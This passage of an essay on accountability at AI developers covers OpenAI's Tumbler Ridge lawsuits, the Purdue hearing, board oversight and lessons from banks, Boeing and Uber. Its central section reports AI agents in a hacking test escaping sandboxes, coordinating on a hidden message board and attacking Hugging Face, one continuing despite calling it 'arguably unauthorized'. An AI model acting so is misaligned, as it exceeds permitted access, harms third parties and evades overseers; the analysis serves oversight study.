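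OpenAI then asked the court to dismiss the cases, which numbered 41 by November. It argued that the US Constitution's free speech protection covers chatbot conversations and that it had no duty to warn the police, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). It also pointed out that none of the shooter's more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. These defences are legitimate, because a company can be sorry about a decision and still deny that the law required a different one.

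OpenAI's resistance to disclosure is harder to reconcile with its apology. British Columbia's privacy office asked the company for information in February and in September ordered it to produce documents. OpenAI is challenging that order (The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026)). It also tried to keep the shooter's ChatGPT conversations sealed, arguing that publication could affect the police investigation. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected most of that request, noting that no Canadian authority had formally asked for secrecy, but she let OpenAI withhold instructions for making weapons (Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026)). In a restorative process, OpenAI would have disclosed much of this material at the start and withheld only what could endanger someone.

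### The Sacklers listen to OxyContin's victims

People harmed by a company rarely get to address its leaders, but some did at a video hearing in a New York bankruptcy court on 10 March 2022. Three members of the Sackler family attended. The family owned Purdue Pharma, which made the opioid painkiller OxyContin. For about two hours, some two dozen people told them about addiction and the deaths of their children, husbands and wives. One couple played the emergency call they had made when they found their son dying. Richard Sackler, who had once run Purdue, joined by audio only, so the speakers could not see him.

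The hearing was part of a settlement in which the Sacklers would pay up to $6 billion. Victims told their stories to the people they held responsible, which mattered to many of them, but the Sacklers listened without replying. In a statement agreed for the settlement, the family said they regretted that OxyContin had become part of the opioid crisis but maintained that they had acted lawfully.

The settlement would also have protected the Sacklers from lawsuits by people who had never agreed to it, but the Supreme Court rejected that in 2024. Under a later deal worth about $7.4 billion, only people who consent give up their claims against the family, and Purdue must publish tens of millions of documents. The victims therefore had to wait years after the hearing for the information they needed to question the Sacklers properly.

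| Case | Who answered, and to whom | What they disclosed | What they offered | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | OpenAI, to the public | Testers' doubts and the reason for launching | Rollback, new tests, notice of updates | Mostly OpenAI |
| Medicare breach, 2026 | Jason Kwon, to Australian politicians | The breach and late notice | Faster notice and a review of past tests | Parliament and a task force, in part |
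| Tumbler Ridge, 2026 | Sam Altman, by letter to the town | That OpenAI had not told the police | Work with governments on prevention | Courts and regulators, if they get the documents |
| Purdue hearing, 2022 | Three Sacklers, by video to victims | Nothing at the hearing | Money, under a settlement | The bankruptcy court |

An AI executive should hand over the documents, then meet the people harmed by the company's model and answer their questions. Kwon answered questions, but not from people his company's model had injured, and the Sacklers faced the bereaved without answering any.

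### Objections and replies

Many people will see an executive's apology as publicity. Kwon's employer wants to do business in Australia, and Altman wrote his letter when lawsuits were already under way. Victims can judge an apology by what the executive gives up or risks in making it, without deciding whether he is sincere. A leader who discloses an embarrassing document, or lets an outsider check a promise, has given them something useful even if his motives are poor. Meeting the victims privately before speaking to the press would also help, since there would be no audience.

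Lawyers commonly advise against admitting fault because plaintiffs can use the admission, but how much this matters depends on where the case is heard. British Columbia's Apology Act of 2006 stops courts from treating an apology as an admission of fault, even if the person apologising accepts blame. California's equivalent rule protects expressions of sympathy but not admissions of fault. The Tumbler Ridge families sued in California partly because, according to their lawyers, British Columbia caps damages for pain and suffering at about C$470,000 and often gives the parents of murdered children nothing. OpenAI has asked for a trial in British Columbia, where Altman's apology would probably do it less legal harm and the families could probably recover less money.

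Other states could copy British Columbia's law, and companies could agree with victims that nothing said in a meeting will be used as evidence, while keeping the underlying documents available to courts. Candour may also cost companies less than their lawyers fear. In 2001, the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when the hospitals were at fault. Kachalia and colleagues found in 2010 that the monthly rate of lawsuits had fallen from 2.13 to 0.75 per 100,000 patient encounters. Malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the policy may not explain the whole drop, but it does not seem to have caused a surge in lawsuits.

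Unequal power is a more serious problem. Tumbler Ridge has about 2,400 people, while OpenAI can afford to file dozens of motions at once. A grieving parent might accept a poor offer to avoid years of litigation, or agree to a meeting out of exhaustion. Paying for victims' lawyers, letting victims negotiate together, and involving a government that has its own right to sue, as British Columbia does, would reduce the imbalance. Attendance should be voluntary and should not affect anyone's right to sue. Because some imbalance would remain, the process is better used alongside courts than in place of them.

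Powerful people may also use repair to buy their way out of punishment, which is roughly what critics accused the Sacklers of doing. Zehr himself did not think restorative justice had to replace prison. Regulators and prosecutors can keep their cases separate, and victims should not have to recommend leniency in return for help. An executive who keeps every promise might reasonably get some credit at sentencing, but only after a court has checked that he kept them. However, an executive facing prosecution will say very little. Prosecutors could agree not to use what he says in the meeting against him, while remaining free to use everything else. He would probably still be guarded, and the victims might have to wait until the criminal case ends for a full answer.

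No agreement will bring back the people who died in Tumbler Ridge or reverse Maya Gebala's brain injury, so repair means meeting the needs that remain, which can be large. Her family still needs care for her, which may cost money for the rest of her life, and others need to know whether a phone call could have prevented the shooting.

When there are too many victims to meet face to face, representatives can speak for a group. South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission took statements from about 21,000 people after apartheid and heard roughly a tenth of them in public. An AI developer could do something similar after a cyberattack that shut down hospitals across a country, provided it still had the money. Purdue went bankrupt, and its victims had to compete with other creditors for what was left. Developers could avoid this by putting money into an independent fund before they release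 their most dangerous models.

A compensation fund would not be enough if a model helped someone start a pandemic. No company could pay for millions of deaths, and its executives could not meaningfully answer to most of the bereaved.

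## Whether warnings reach the overseers and whether they act

Internal oversight has to work before a disaster such as a pandemic, because nobody could repair the damage afterward. Overseers have to learn of a danger while they can still stop it, and their decision has to hold up against objections from the chief executive, investors and staff. The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented test of whether warnings reach the top. The OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023 is the best test of whether overseers can prevail.

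### Two months of signs at OpenAI

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to break into software by exploiting its flaws. They worked inside sandboxes, virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. They could still fetch software from an internal store called Artifactory. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. A research prototype that the company did not plan to release was responsible for most of the attack.

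On 12 May an agent in a training run could not find a file it needed and left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for it. Other agents began leaving notes too, and by 26 May some had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. OpenAI writes in its technical report that around that date an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board and agents going online without permission. The company has not identified the team or said whom the team told. OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the breach.

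The next warning reached people whose job was to respond to it. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious scanning of the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the run. They may not have realised that some agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory the day before. But they knew that agents in a hacking test were moving around the company's network, and it is hard to see what OpenAI would have lost by pausing the test for a day.

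The agents used Artifactory so heavily that it crashed late on 4 July. The next day responders found the takeover, shut Artifactory down and cancelled the agents' credentials. They then built a replacement, which happened to erase the message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders of this response did not know about the message board or how much the agents' communication mattered. Yet responders had identified the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen an agent using it in May. Apparently, nobody with the authority to act had all the information the company held.

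OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. The intruders in the earlier break-in were its own models, and it was about to give them the same test again, so closing the hole and changing the passwords would protect it less than after a break-in by outsiders. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of its models, and some of those were probably impossible, which gave the agents a strong reason to cheat. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, an agent reached the internet again.

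Whoever approved the restart had the best remaining chance of preventing the attack, and OpenAI has not said who it was. The company now promises clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, which suggests that responsibility was unclear in July. After the most severe alerts, responders are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, which reverses the assumption behind the advice of 27 June.

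METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, describes what the agents did next. OpenAI started tens of thousands of them, about 1,200 used a new message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. No public account describes anyone at OpenAI noticing at the time. The company had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It already ran this software on much of its training and internal coding, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The agents left plenty of written evidence. One reasoned that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but kept pursuing its goal, while others called it unethical and refused to take part.

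Hugging Face found the intrusion itself and went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible, as Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*. It announced the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, agents attacking OpenAI's own systems set off an alert at the company. On 20 July its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and linked the agents to the Hugging Face attack.

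Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* relays a different version from Reuters, whose two sources said OpenAI realised on 16 July, after Hugging Face published its post. In both versions, OpenAI learned what its agents had done only after the victim announced the hack.

### What the board committee knew

Nothing public shows that OpenAI told its Safety and Security Committee about the sightings in May, the advice of 27 June, the takeover of Artifactory or the restart. All four fell within the committee's remit, which covers safety in developing models as well as in releasing them. The first sign of its involvement came after the breach, in late July, when a spokesperson said the company's review had "oversight from our Safety and Security Committee" (Shah 2026, *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency*).

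One possible reason for the silence is that OpenAI treated the early signs as a security problem. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood even the breach itself primarily as a security problem. The July event was both a crash in a software store, which sounds like a matter for engineers, and a model repeatedly escaping from its sandbox, which sounds like a matter for directors.

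METR and Redwood could not determine who knew what because OpenAI limited their investigation, which did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems or the company's own investigation. Their three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and worked from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, all produced by agents. These records are excellent evidence of how the agents reasoned, but they contain almost nothing about what employees told their managers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's own report also omitted the instructions its researchers gave the agents.

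The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" the signs, and there is some evidence that executives ignored them. Better monitoring and clearer reporting would help staff notice signs they might otherwise miss, but would do little to stop executives from ignoring them.

### Staff who warned and staff who left

Months before the breach, two employees emailed top executives to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, The New York Times, September 2026). The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that OpenAI could release its models on time. The employees say the company added no protections.

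According to DT Next's reprint of the article, employees said that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that Altman was not closely involved. The article does not name the executives who answered the emails.

The account is based on messages the reporters saw and on employees who spoke anonymously, and it includes little of the executives' side. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for raising them. Even so, the emails are more damaging than anything in the technical report. Employees warned about the monitoring that later failed, and their warning reached people who could have fixed it. Those people considered the warning but gave priority to the release schedule.

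Nothing public shows that anyone passed the emails to the committee. California's SB 53 would probably not have required it, because these were emails to executives rather than anonymous disclosures. Even the act's quarterly reports to directors might have come too late, since the attack came about six weeks after the sightings in late May. Employees overruled by executives need a faster, direct route to the committee.

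Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, argues that OpenAI should replace its management and that its directors should be liable if they do nothing. Directors who never heard about the emails would have a good defence under Delaware law for what happened in July. Their defence would be much weaker if they ignored the same problem after September, when the press had reported it.

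Resignations are another kind of warning, and overseers can hardly miss them. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling AI more capable than people, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power, although OpenAI had promised it a fifth of what it had secured. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who led the team with him, left the same week, and OpenAI dissolved the team. That October it disbanded another team, which had advised on whether the company and the world were ready for more powerful AI. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety, later testified that she left at the end of 2024 after OpenAI disbanded two safety teams, according to Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud*. Not For Private Gain notes that the head of safety systems announced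 his departure in July 2026, days before the breach.

A safety employee's departure is not necessarily a protest. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who went to Anthropic in August 2024 to do the same kind of safety research, said that OpenAI had supported that work. The silence of employees who left earlier doesn't show that they had no concerns, because until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The committee could learn a good deal by interviewing every departing safety employee in private, which would take a few hours a month. OpenAI has not said whether the committee does this.

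### Models that OpenAI delayed

The best evidence that oversight works at OpenAI is the testimony of Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, in the Musk case. "There were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models," he said. He added that the committee had delayed models on many other occasions by asking for more information before its final review, and that the company had not pushed back. Not For Private Gain, which is generally critical of OpenAI, calls this encouraging.

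Kolter said it under oath, so it deserves some weight. But the passages the campaign quotes do not specify the models, the risks or the length of the delays. The committee may have stopped something dangerous, or asked for another week of testing on a model that was nearly ready. The lack of pushback could mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee's requests have been easy to grant.

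Kolter was describing pre-release reviews. Management has to bring the committee a model and its test results before a release, so the committee only needs to read them and object, but if something goes wrong during testing, somebody has to decide to tell the committee. According to the court transcript, he testified on 12 May 2026, the day an agent first posted on the message board that OpenAI's leaders would not learn about for weeks.

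In August, after the breach, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold and moved staff to security and safety, at what it called significant cost. It wrote on 26 August that the large run was still on hold, then restarted it on 28 August.

In September, after disclosing that its agents had probed US government websites, OpenAI paused training of its latest models. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Days later OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT‑6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters.

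| Decision | Who made it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal delays, by May 2026 | The committee requested them | Kolter's testimony |
| Other delays while the committee waited for data | The committee, indirectly | Kolter's testimony |
| Pause in training, August 2026 | Undisclosed | OpenAI's own account, which says "we" |
| Restart of the largest run, 28 August | Undisclosed | OpenAI's announcement |
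| Wider pause, September 2026 | Undisclosed | Press reports |
| Shelving of GPT‑6.1 Astra | Undisclosed | Press reports |

Management probably made the last four decisions, since it was running the response and OpenAI would have had good reason to publicise it if a committee had stopped its biggest training run. The decisions still count in favour of internal oversight, because they were expensive and no law required them.

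The August pause is the weaker example, since OpenAI was already under outside pressure. Shah reports that in late July Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, publicly demanded complete records of the attack. The shelving of GPT‑6.1 Astra is better evidence, because the problem appeared in OpenAI's own tests and the company acted before releasing the model. But if management made these decisions alone, it can reverse them alone. Supporters of independent committees want someone else to have a say in the restart, and OpenAI has not said whether anyone else did.

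### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

In 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board could dismiss the chief executive by a simple majority, and investors had no vote. On Friday 17 November four of its six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had been "not consistently candid" with them. The four were Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner and the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered jobs to Altman and to anyone who followed him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, including Sutskever, who had changed his mind. By late Tuesday Altman had a deal to return, under which Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats.

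Toner thinks the board acted because it could no longer do its job. She told the TED AI Show in May 2024 that Altman had withheld information and misrepresented events for years. She said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and could not tell how well the company's safety processes worked because Altman had described them inaccurately. McCauley testified similarly at the Musk trial. "We did not have a high degree of confidence that we were informed," she said, according to Courthouse News.

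Other accounts support them on how information reached the board. Keach Hagey writes in *The Optimist* (2025), her biography of Altman, that the directors learned Microsoft had tested GPT‑4 in India without the required safety approval when an employee stopped one of them in a corridor after a board meeting. Sutskever said in a 2025 deposition that he sent his 52-page memo about Altman only to the independent directors because he feared Altman would find a way to make the matter disappear. Because the board depended on corridor conversations and secret memos, it did not have a working reporting system.

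Toner and McCauley concluded in The Economist that AI companies cannot be trusted to govern themselves under the pressure of profit. Bret Taylor, who had become chair of the board, and his fellow director Larry Summers disagreed in the same magazine. They cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had interviewed dozens of people, read more than 30,000 documents and rejected the idea that any safety concern had made it necessary to replace Altman. According to OpenAI's summary, the review found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, and that the board had acted within its discretion but Altman's conduct did not require his removal. On this reading, the directors mishandled a dispute about Altman himself, giving the staff almost no explanation and failing to foresee the reaction.

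These readings are easier to reconcile than either side suggests. According to OpenAI's summary, WilmerHale concluded that worries about product safety had not caused the dismissal. Toner complained that the board could not rely on what it heard about safety. A director who no longer believes what the chief executive says has a safety problem even if every current product is harmless, because the next warning may have to come through that executive. Taylor and Summers have the stronger argument about method. The directors asked hundreds of people to risk their jobs and shares on evidence the board would not show them. Toner answers that staff believed the company would collapse unless Altman returned, and that many feared retaliation. That may be true, but a board that expected such loyalty needed a better explanation ready on the Friday it dismissed him.

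The Musk trial did not resolve the dispute. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit boards, testified for Musk's side that a board could not accept a chief executive who released a model without a safety review and falsely claimed that none was required, according to Piedmont Exedra. He was assuming facts that Musk's lawyers still had to prove. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that the jury sided with Altman, but Musk's complaint was that the founders had taken over a charity for their own profit. Musk plans to appeal.

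Supporters of internal oversight can fairly say that the committee can now delay a model, a less drastic step than firing the chief executive. Staff will threaten to resign over the firing of a chief executive they admire, but few would do so over a month's delay. D'Angelo, the only one of the four who kept his seat, later joined the committee, so at least one member has seen the consequences of a firing. But nobody outside the company has seen the committee halt something that management badly wanted to keep. Stopping the largest training run for six months against Altman's wishes would probably be a much harder test than either delay Kolter described, and investors and employees with valuable shares would have reason to side with Altman.

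### Records that would settle the dispute

The public record does not show whether the committee never heard about the escapes in May and June, or heard about them and let the tests continue. If it was not told, it needs a rule that makes staff report every escape to it directly. If it knew and did nothing, it needs different members or an outside authority that can overrule it.

A few documents would answer most of this:

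- a dated list of what the committee received about agents leaving their sandboxes between 26 May and 20 July;
- the role of the person who approved the restart on 7 July, and what that person had read about the message board;
- the model, the reason and the length of each of the two delays that Kolter described;
- the committee's minutes on the pauses of August and September, the restart on 28 August and GPT‑6.1 Astra;
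- the emails from the two employees, with the executives' replies;
- the full WilmerHale review, of which OpenAI has published only a summary.

Not For Private Gain also calls for disclosure of the resolution in which the Foundation's board defined the committee's authority. OpenAI could reasonably remove technical details that would help a hacker or a competitor, but the date of a briefing to the committee would help neither.

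Shareholders probably cannot get the committee's papers. Their inspection rights cover the records of the company they own shares in, and the committee belongs to the nonprofit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware have a better chance of getting the papers, because they oversee the nonprofit and negotiated the committee's powers. California could also seek the committee's minutes as evidence in its lawsuit against OpenAI.

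METR wants companies to track incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases of agents from major developers acting against their users' intentions, escaping tests or faking results. METR asks to run the models involved and analyse their training data. That would help explain the agents' behaviour, but investigators would also need to interview employees and read what they sent their superiors. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* wanted OpenAI to give a neutral body the access and editorial independence of the US National Transportation Safety Board, whose air crash investigators examine the wreckage and also ask what the airline's managers knew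 about the fault.

OpenAI can close the most obvious gap without waiting for an investigation. Its outline of the new incident protocol mentions the alignment, safety, security and training teams, but not the committee. The protocol could require staff to tell Kolter within a day whenever an agent leaves its sandbox, and prohibit restarting the test until he replies.

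## Whether personal exposure makes leaders more careful

A rule that put Kolter in charge of every restart would tie one person's reputation to each decision. Supporters of naming individuals expect that person to take more care. Sceptics expect the company to blame that person when something goes wrong, or expect the person to avoid learning anything they might later have to explain. There is almost no evidence either way from AI developers, because no court or regulator seems to have penalised one of their executives for a dangerous release. Banks, aircraft makers and corporate security departments have longer experience with naming individuals.

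Most of the research concerns leaders who are not personally exposed. American studies of banks mostly cover risk officers who have a title, a large salary and a place on the executive team but do not risk a fine or a ban if the bank fails. These studies show whether appointing a specialist makes a company more careful, but not whether fear of personal penalties does.

### Chief risk officers at American banks

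A chief risk officer monitors risk across all of a bank's businesses. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) used hand-gathered data to score the risk management of 72 large American banking groups every year from 1994 to 2009. These groups held 78% of the industry's assets in 2007. Four of the six measures concerned the officer: whether the bank had one, whether the officer was an executive, whether the officer was among the bank's five best-paid people, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were how often the board's risk committee met and whether any of its independent members had worked in finance.

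The study's main measure of danger was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. It was 4.7% across the sample. Where risk management was one standard deviation stronger, tail risk the next year was between 5.4% and 13.2% lower, depending on the statistical method. That would mean a fall of roughly 4.1% to 4.4% on those days instead of 4.7%. Banks with stronger risk management before the crisis also had fewer bad loans in 2007 and 2008.

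A cautious bank may both hire a strong risk officer and take fewer risks, so a link between the two doesn't show that the officer reduced the risk. Ellul and Yerramilli partly addressed this by comparing each bank with itself in other years, which controls for traits of the bank that never change. They also looked at how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk management between 1998 and 2000, after a financial crisis in Russia and a change in American banking law. A bank whose peers were all hiring risk officers probably felt some pressure to do the same, whatever its own appetite for risk. Banks that this pressure pushed towards stronger controls still had lower tail risk.

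The test is clever, but banks of the same size have more in common than their hiring habits. Ellul and Yerramilli believe that strong controls restrain risk, and that changes in a bank's appetite for risk affect both its controls and the risks it takes. They admit that these two effects are very hard to separate. They also found that the banks that suffered most in 1998 had weaker risk management over the next decade and did not improve it any faster than other banks. This supports the sceptics because it suggests that a bank's culture may determine both its risks and its controls.

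The officer's standing alone did not explain the result either. When the officer's relative pay and the quality of the board committee replaced the overall score, and each bank was compared with itself over time, neither measure had a clear link to tail risk. During the crisis, lower tail risk was associated mainly with a better committee. This is mildly encouraging for OpenAI, whose committee has an expert chair, and less so for Anthropic, whose two-person committee has no AI expert.

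The sociologists Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin reached nearly the opposite conclusion in a 2017 study of the 157 largest American banks from 1995 to 2010. According to the University of Toronto, where Pernell worked, banks with a chief risk officer held substantially more of the riskiest derivatives, such as credit derivatives and privately negotiated swaps, but not more of the older, safer kinds, such as futures.

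Pernell offers two explanations. Risk managers had lost influence during the 1990s boom and won it back by promising to help banks earn more from the risks they took, so some of the new officers saw exotic derivatives as a standard tool. Their colleagues may also have become less careful because someone else was now in charge of risk.

The contrast between kinds of derivative partly addresses selection, since a bank that simply wanted to trade more would probably have bought more futures too. But banks planning to expand in credit derivatives may still have hired risk officers for that purpose. JP Morgan's holdings of credit derivatives grew more than twentyfold between 2002, when it promoted a chief risk officer, and 2008, but the whole market was booming in those years.

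The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created a better test because it forced some banks to make appointments they had not chosen. Banks with at least $50 billion in assets had to have a chief risk officer who reported to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. Those with at least $10 billion had to have the committee. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) used data on 94 banks from 2005 to 2015 to compare banks that had to create the post or committee with banks that the law also covered but that already had one. Both groups faced the law's other new rules, so any difference in how their risk changed should have come from the new officer or committee.

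An earlier version of the study found that the risk committee made no difference, and found weak evidence that the risk officer increased risk. The published version, *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, reports no evidence that either had any effect. Balasubramanyan and colleagues (2023) also wanted to compare banks just above each size threshold with banks just below it, but too few banks were near $50 billion to do this for officers. Stulz and Tompkins likewise found that setting up a board risk committee does not, on average, reduce a bank's risk. The committees may still be useful, because a bank that trusts its controls may sensibly take more risk.

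These results are more consistent than they seem, because Ellul and Yerramilli measured the strength of the whole risk function, while the Dodd-Frank study measured whether a bank had the post. A law that only made AI developers appoint a safety officer would probably achieve little, so New York may not have lost much when it dropped its requirement for "senior personnel". But banks already had supervisors, capital rules and decades of loss data before they hired a risk officer. The same appointment might matter more at a developer that has none of these.

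The outcome these studies measure, movement in share prices, also suits banks much better than AI. A bank's share price moves every day, so researchers can see small changes in risk. Share prices reflect danger to shareholders, whereas the worst AI accidents would mostly hurt other people. A study like this also couldn't detect a pattern in disasters that might happen once in 50 years.

### Bankers with their own property at stake

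The best evidence that exposure itself makes people careful comes from nineteenth-century New England, where bankers could lose their own property if their bank failed. Before and during the period studied in *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021), states passed laws that protected a married woman's property from her husband's creditors. A banker who married after his state's law changed therefore had less of his household's wealth at stake than one who had married before.

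Banks whose managers had married after the change borrowed more heavily and were more likely to renew bad loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression that followed 1873. The design handles selection unusually well because a banker is unlikely to have chosen his wedding date in order to run a riskier bank.

Each of Anthropic's founders owns billions of dollars of its shares, so they would already suffer if the company collapsed, but they would lose much less if a model hurt strangers and the share price recovered. The New England bankers, by contrast, lost their money automatically, without anyone having to prove fault, in slumps that came every decade or two. A catastrophe caused by AI might seem much more remote, so personal exposure would probably work better if lawmakers tied it to smaller and more frequent events, such as failing to report a model's escape from a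 test environment.

### What Britain's regime has changed

Britain's senior managers regime, under which regulators can fine or ban a named banker, is the closest thing to a modern test of personal exposure. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which oversees the soundness of banks and insurers, reviewed the regime's first years in its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). Among survey respondents, 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms said the regime had changed behaviour for the better.

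Those figures are less impressive than they look. Lindsay Reid, writing for a professional body, objected in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the survey covered fewer than 10% of the 1,500 firms concerned. A bigger problem than the sample size is that the regulator ran the survey, and few firms would want to tell it that its flagship reform had failed. The PRA itself urged caution for this reason.

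It also cited a survey of bank employees by the independent Banking Standards Board. The share who believed their leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. This evidence is more persuasive because staff had no reason to flatter the regulator. But the survey had no comparison group outside the regime, and the mix of employees surveyed changed over the period.

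Regulators have punished few people. Between January 2016 and late 2020, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) opened investigations into 26 individuals, and most of the cases it had completed concerned breaches of the older rules. Firms must also tell the PRA when they discipline someone for breaking the conduct rules. In about four and a half years, they reported 16 such cases among the holders of roughly 7,850 senior manager posts, a number the PRA considered modest.

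A lack of recorded misconduct among senior bankers could mean that they behaved very well or that their employers avoided writing things down. Firms told the PRA that they were nervous about hiring anyone whose mandatory reference from a former employer included a critical comment, and that employees were sensitive about such comments. Employers who know that one sentence could end a career may prefer to deal with problems informally. UK Finance's *SMCR*, which summarises a survey of the trade body's members, reports that managers understood clearly how regulators could hold them to account, but that some critics thought the regime had led firms to concentrate on recording decisions and neglect their wider culture.

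Pay data provide a more rigorous test than opinions. Between 2014 and 2018, banks and insurers reported nearly 400 events that led them to cut a responsible person's variable pay. The PRA could not show that the senior managers regime made these cuts larger or more frequent, because its pay rules predated the regime.

The regime seems to have done more through ordinary supervision than through punishment. About 70% of the PRA's supervisors said the regime had helped them hold individuals to account. Sam Woods, who runs the PRA, said in 2018 that when it set priorities for a bank it would ask "which senior manager is on the hook to deliver them". A supervisor who asks this several times a year can influence a manager without fining anyone. Frontier developers have no equivalent supervisor, so a version for AI that copied only the penalties would leave out much of what made the British regime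 useful.

Recent reforms suggest that the UK government wants to keep naming responsible individuals while reducing the paperwork. In 2025 it consulted on reducing the number of posts that need approval in advance, and on taking the rules for less senior staff out of statute. *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* records 58 responses. Together with the regulators, the government aims to halve the regime's burden while keeping individual accountability "robust". Approval in advance may be the easiest part to reduce. In the year to September 2020 firms made 1,360 applications and withdrew 98, and the PRA had never formally rejected one.

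### Boeing's safety committee

Boeing tried the arrangements that people now recommend for AI developers. Its board set up an Aerospace Safety Committee in August 2019, after the two 737 MAX crashes that led to the shareholder suit in Delaware. In January 2021 the company appointed Mike Delaney, an experienced engineer, as its first chief aerospace safety officer.

On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused doorway blew off a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX shortly after it left Portland, Oregon. All 177 people on board survived. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that Boeing workers had removed the panel at the factory to reach damaged rivets, then put it back without its four bolts, and that nobody had recorded the removal. The NTSB blamed Boeing for not giving workers adequate training, guidance and oversight, and noted that staff had struggled for years to follow the company's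 procedure for removing parts.

One accident doesn't prove that the committee failed, since nobody can count the accidents it prevented. But a safety officer's system should catch an undocumented repair, and the long-standing trouble with the procedure was a warning that could have reached the directors.

In February 2024, an expert panel set up by Congress reported problems in Boeing's safety culture that may explain what went wrong. The panel, which began its review in 2023, interviewed more than 250 people and read over 4,000 pages of documents. It found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees. Employees were unsure which of the company's several channels for reporting safety concerns to use and when, and many preferred to tell their own manager. Some, including engineers who did safety checks on behalf of the federal regulator, doubted that Boeing would protect them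 from retaliation if they spoke up.

Boeing had a named officer, a board committee and a written policy against retaliation, but its staff still did not fully trust the system. After the accident, the company urged employees to use its reporting portal, and it said that submissions in the first two months of 2024 were more than 500% higher than a year earlier. Because the officer and the committee were already in place, the increase suggests that employees had been holding back concerns or had started to believe that someone would act on them.

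Boeing's leaders did eventually face consequences. In March 2024 chief executive Dave Calhoun, the board's chair and the head of the commercial aircraft business all announced that they were leaving. Shareholders and airline customers could press for these departures because no founder controlled the company. Anthropic's founders have too many votes for shareholders to force them out in the same way, and OpenAI's staff supported Altman.

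AI developers are also in a weaker position than Boeing, which had detailed federal standards for its aircraft and an independent body to investigate the accident, and still missed the warning. Their one advantage is plenty of near misses, such as OpenAI's dozens of reported losses of control. Airlines use near misses to find a fault before it kills anyone.

### The specialist and the chief executive

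In 2016 hackers took the personal data of 57 million Uber customers and drivers. Joe Sullivan, the company's chief security officer, arranged to pay them $100,000 through a programme meant for researchers who report flaws, and had them sign nondisclosure agreements. The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating an earlier breach at Uber. Sullivan had testified to the agency days before he learned of the new breach, but he did not tell the agency about it. A new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, dismissed him and disclosed the breach in 2017.

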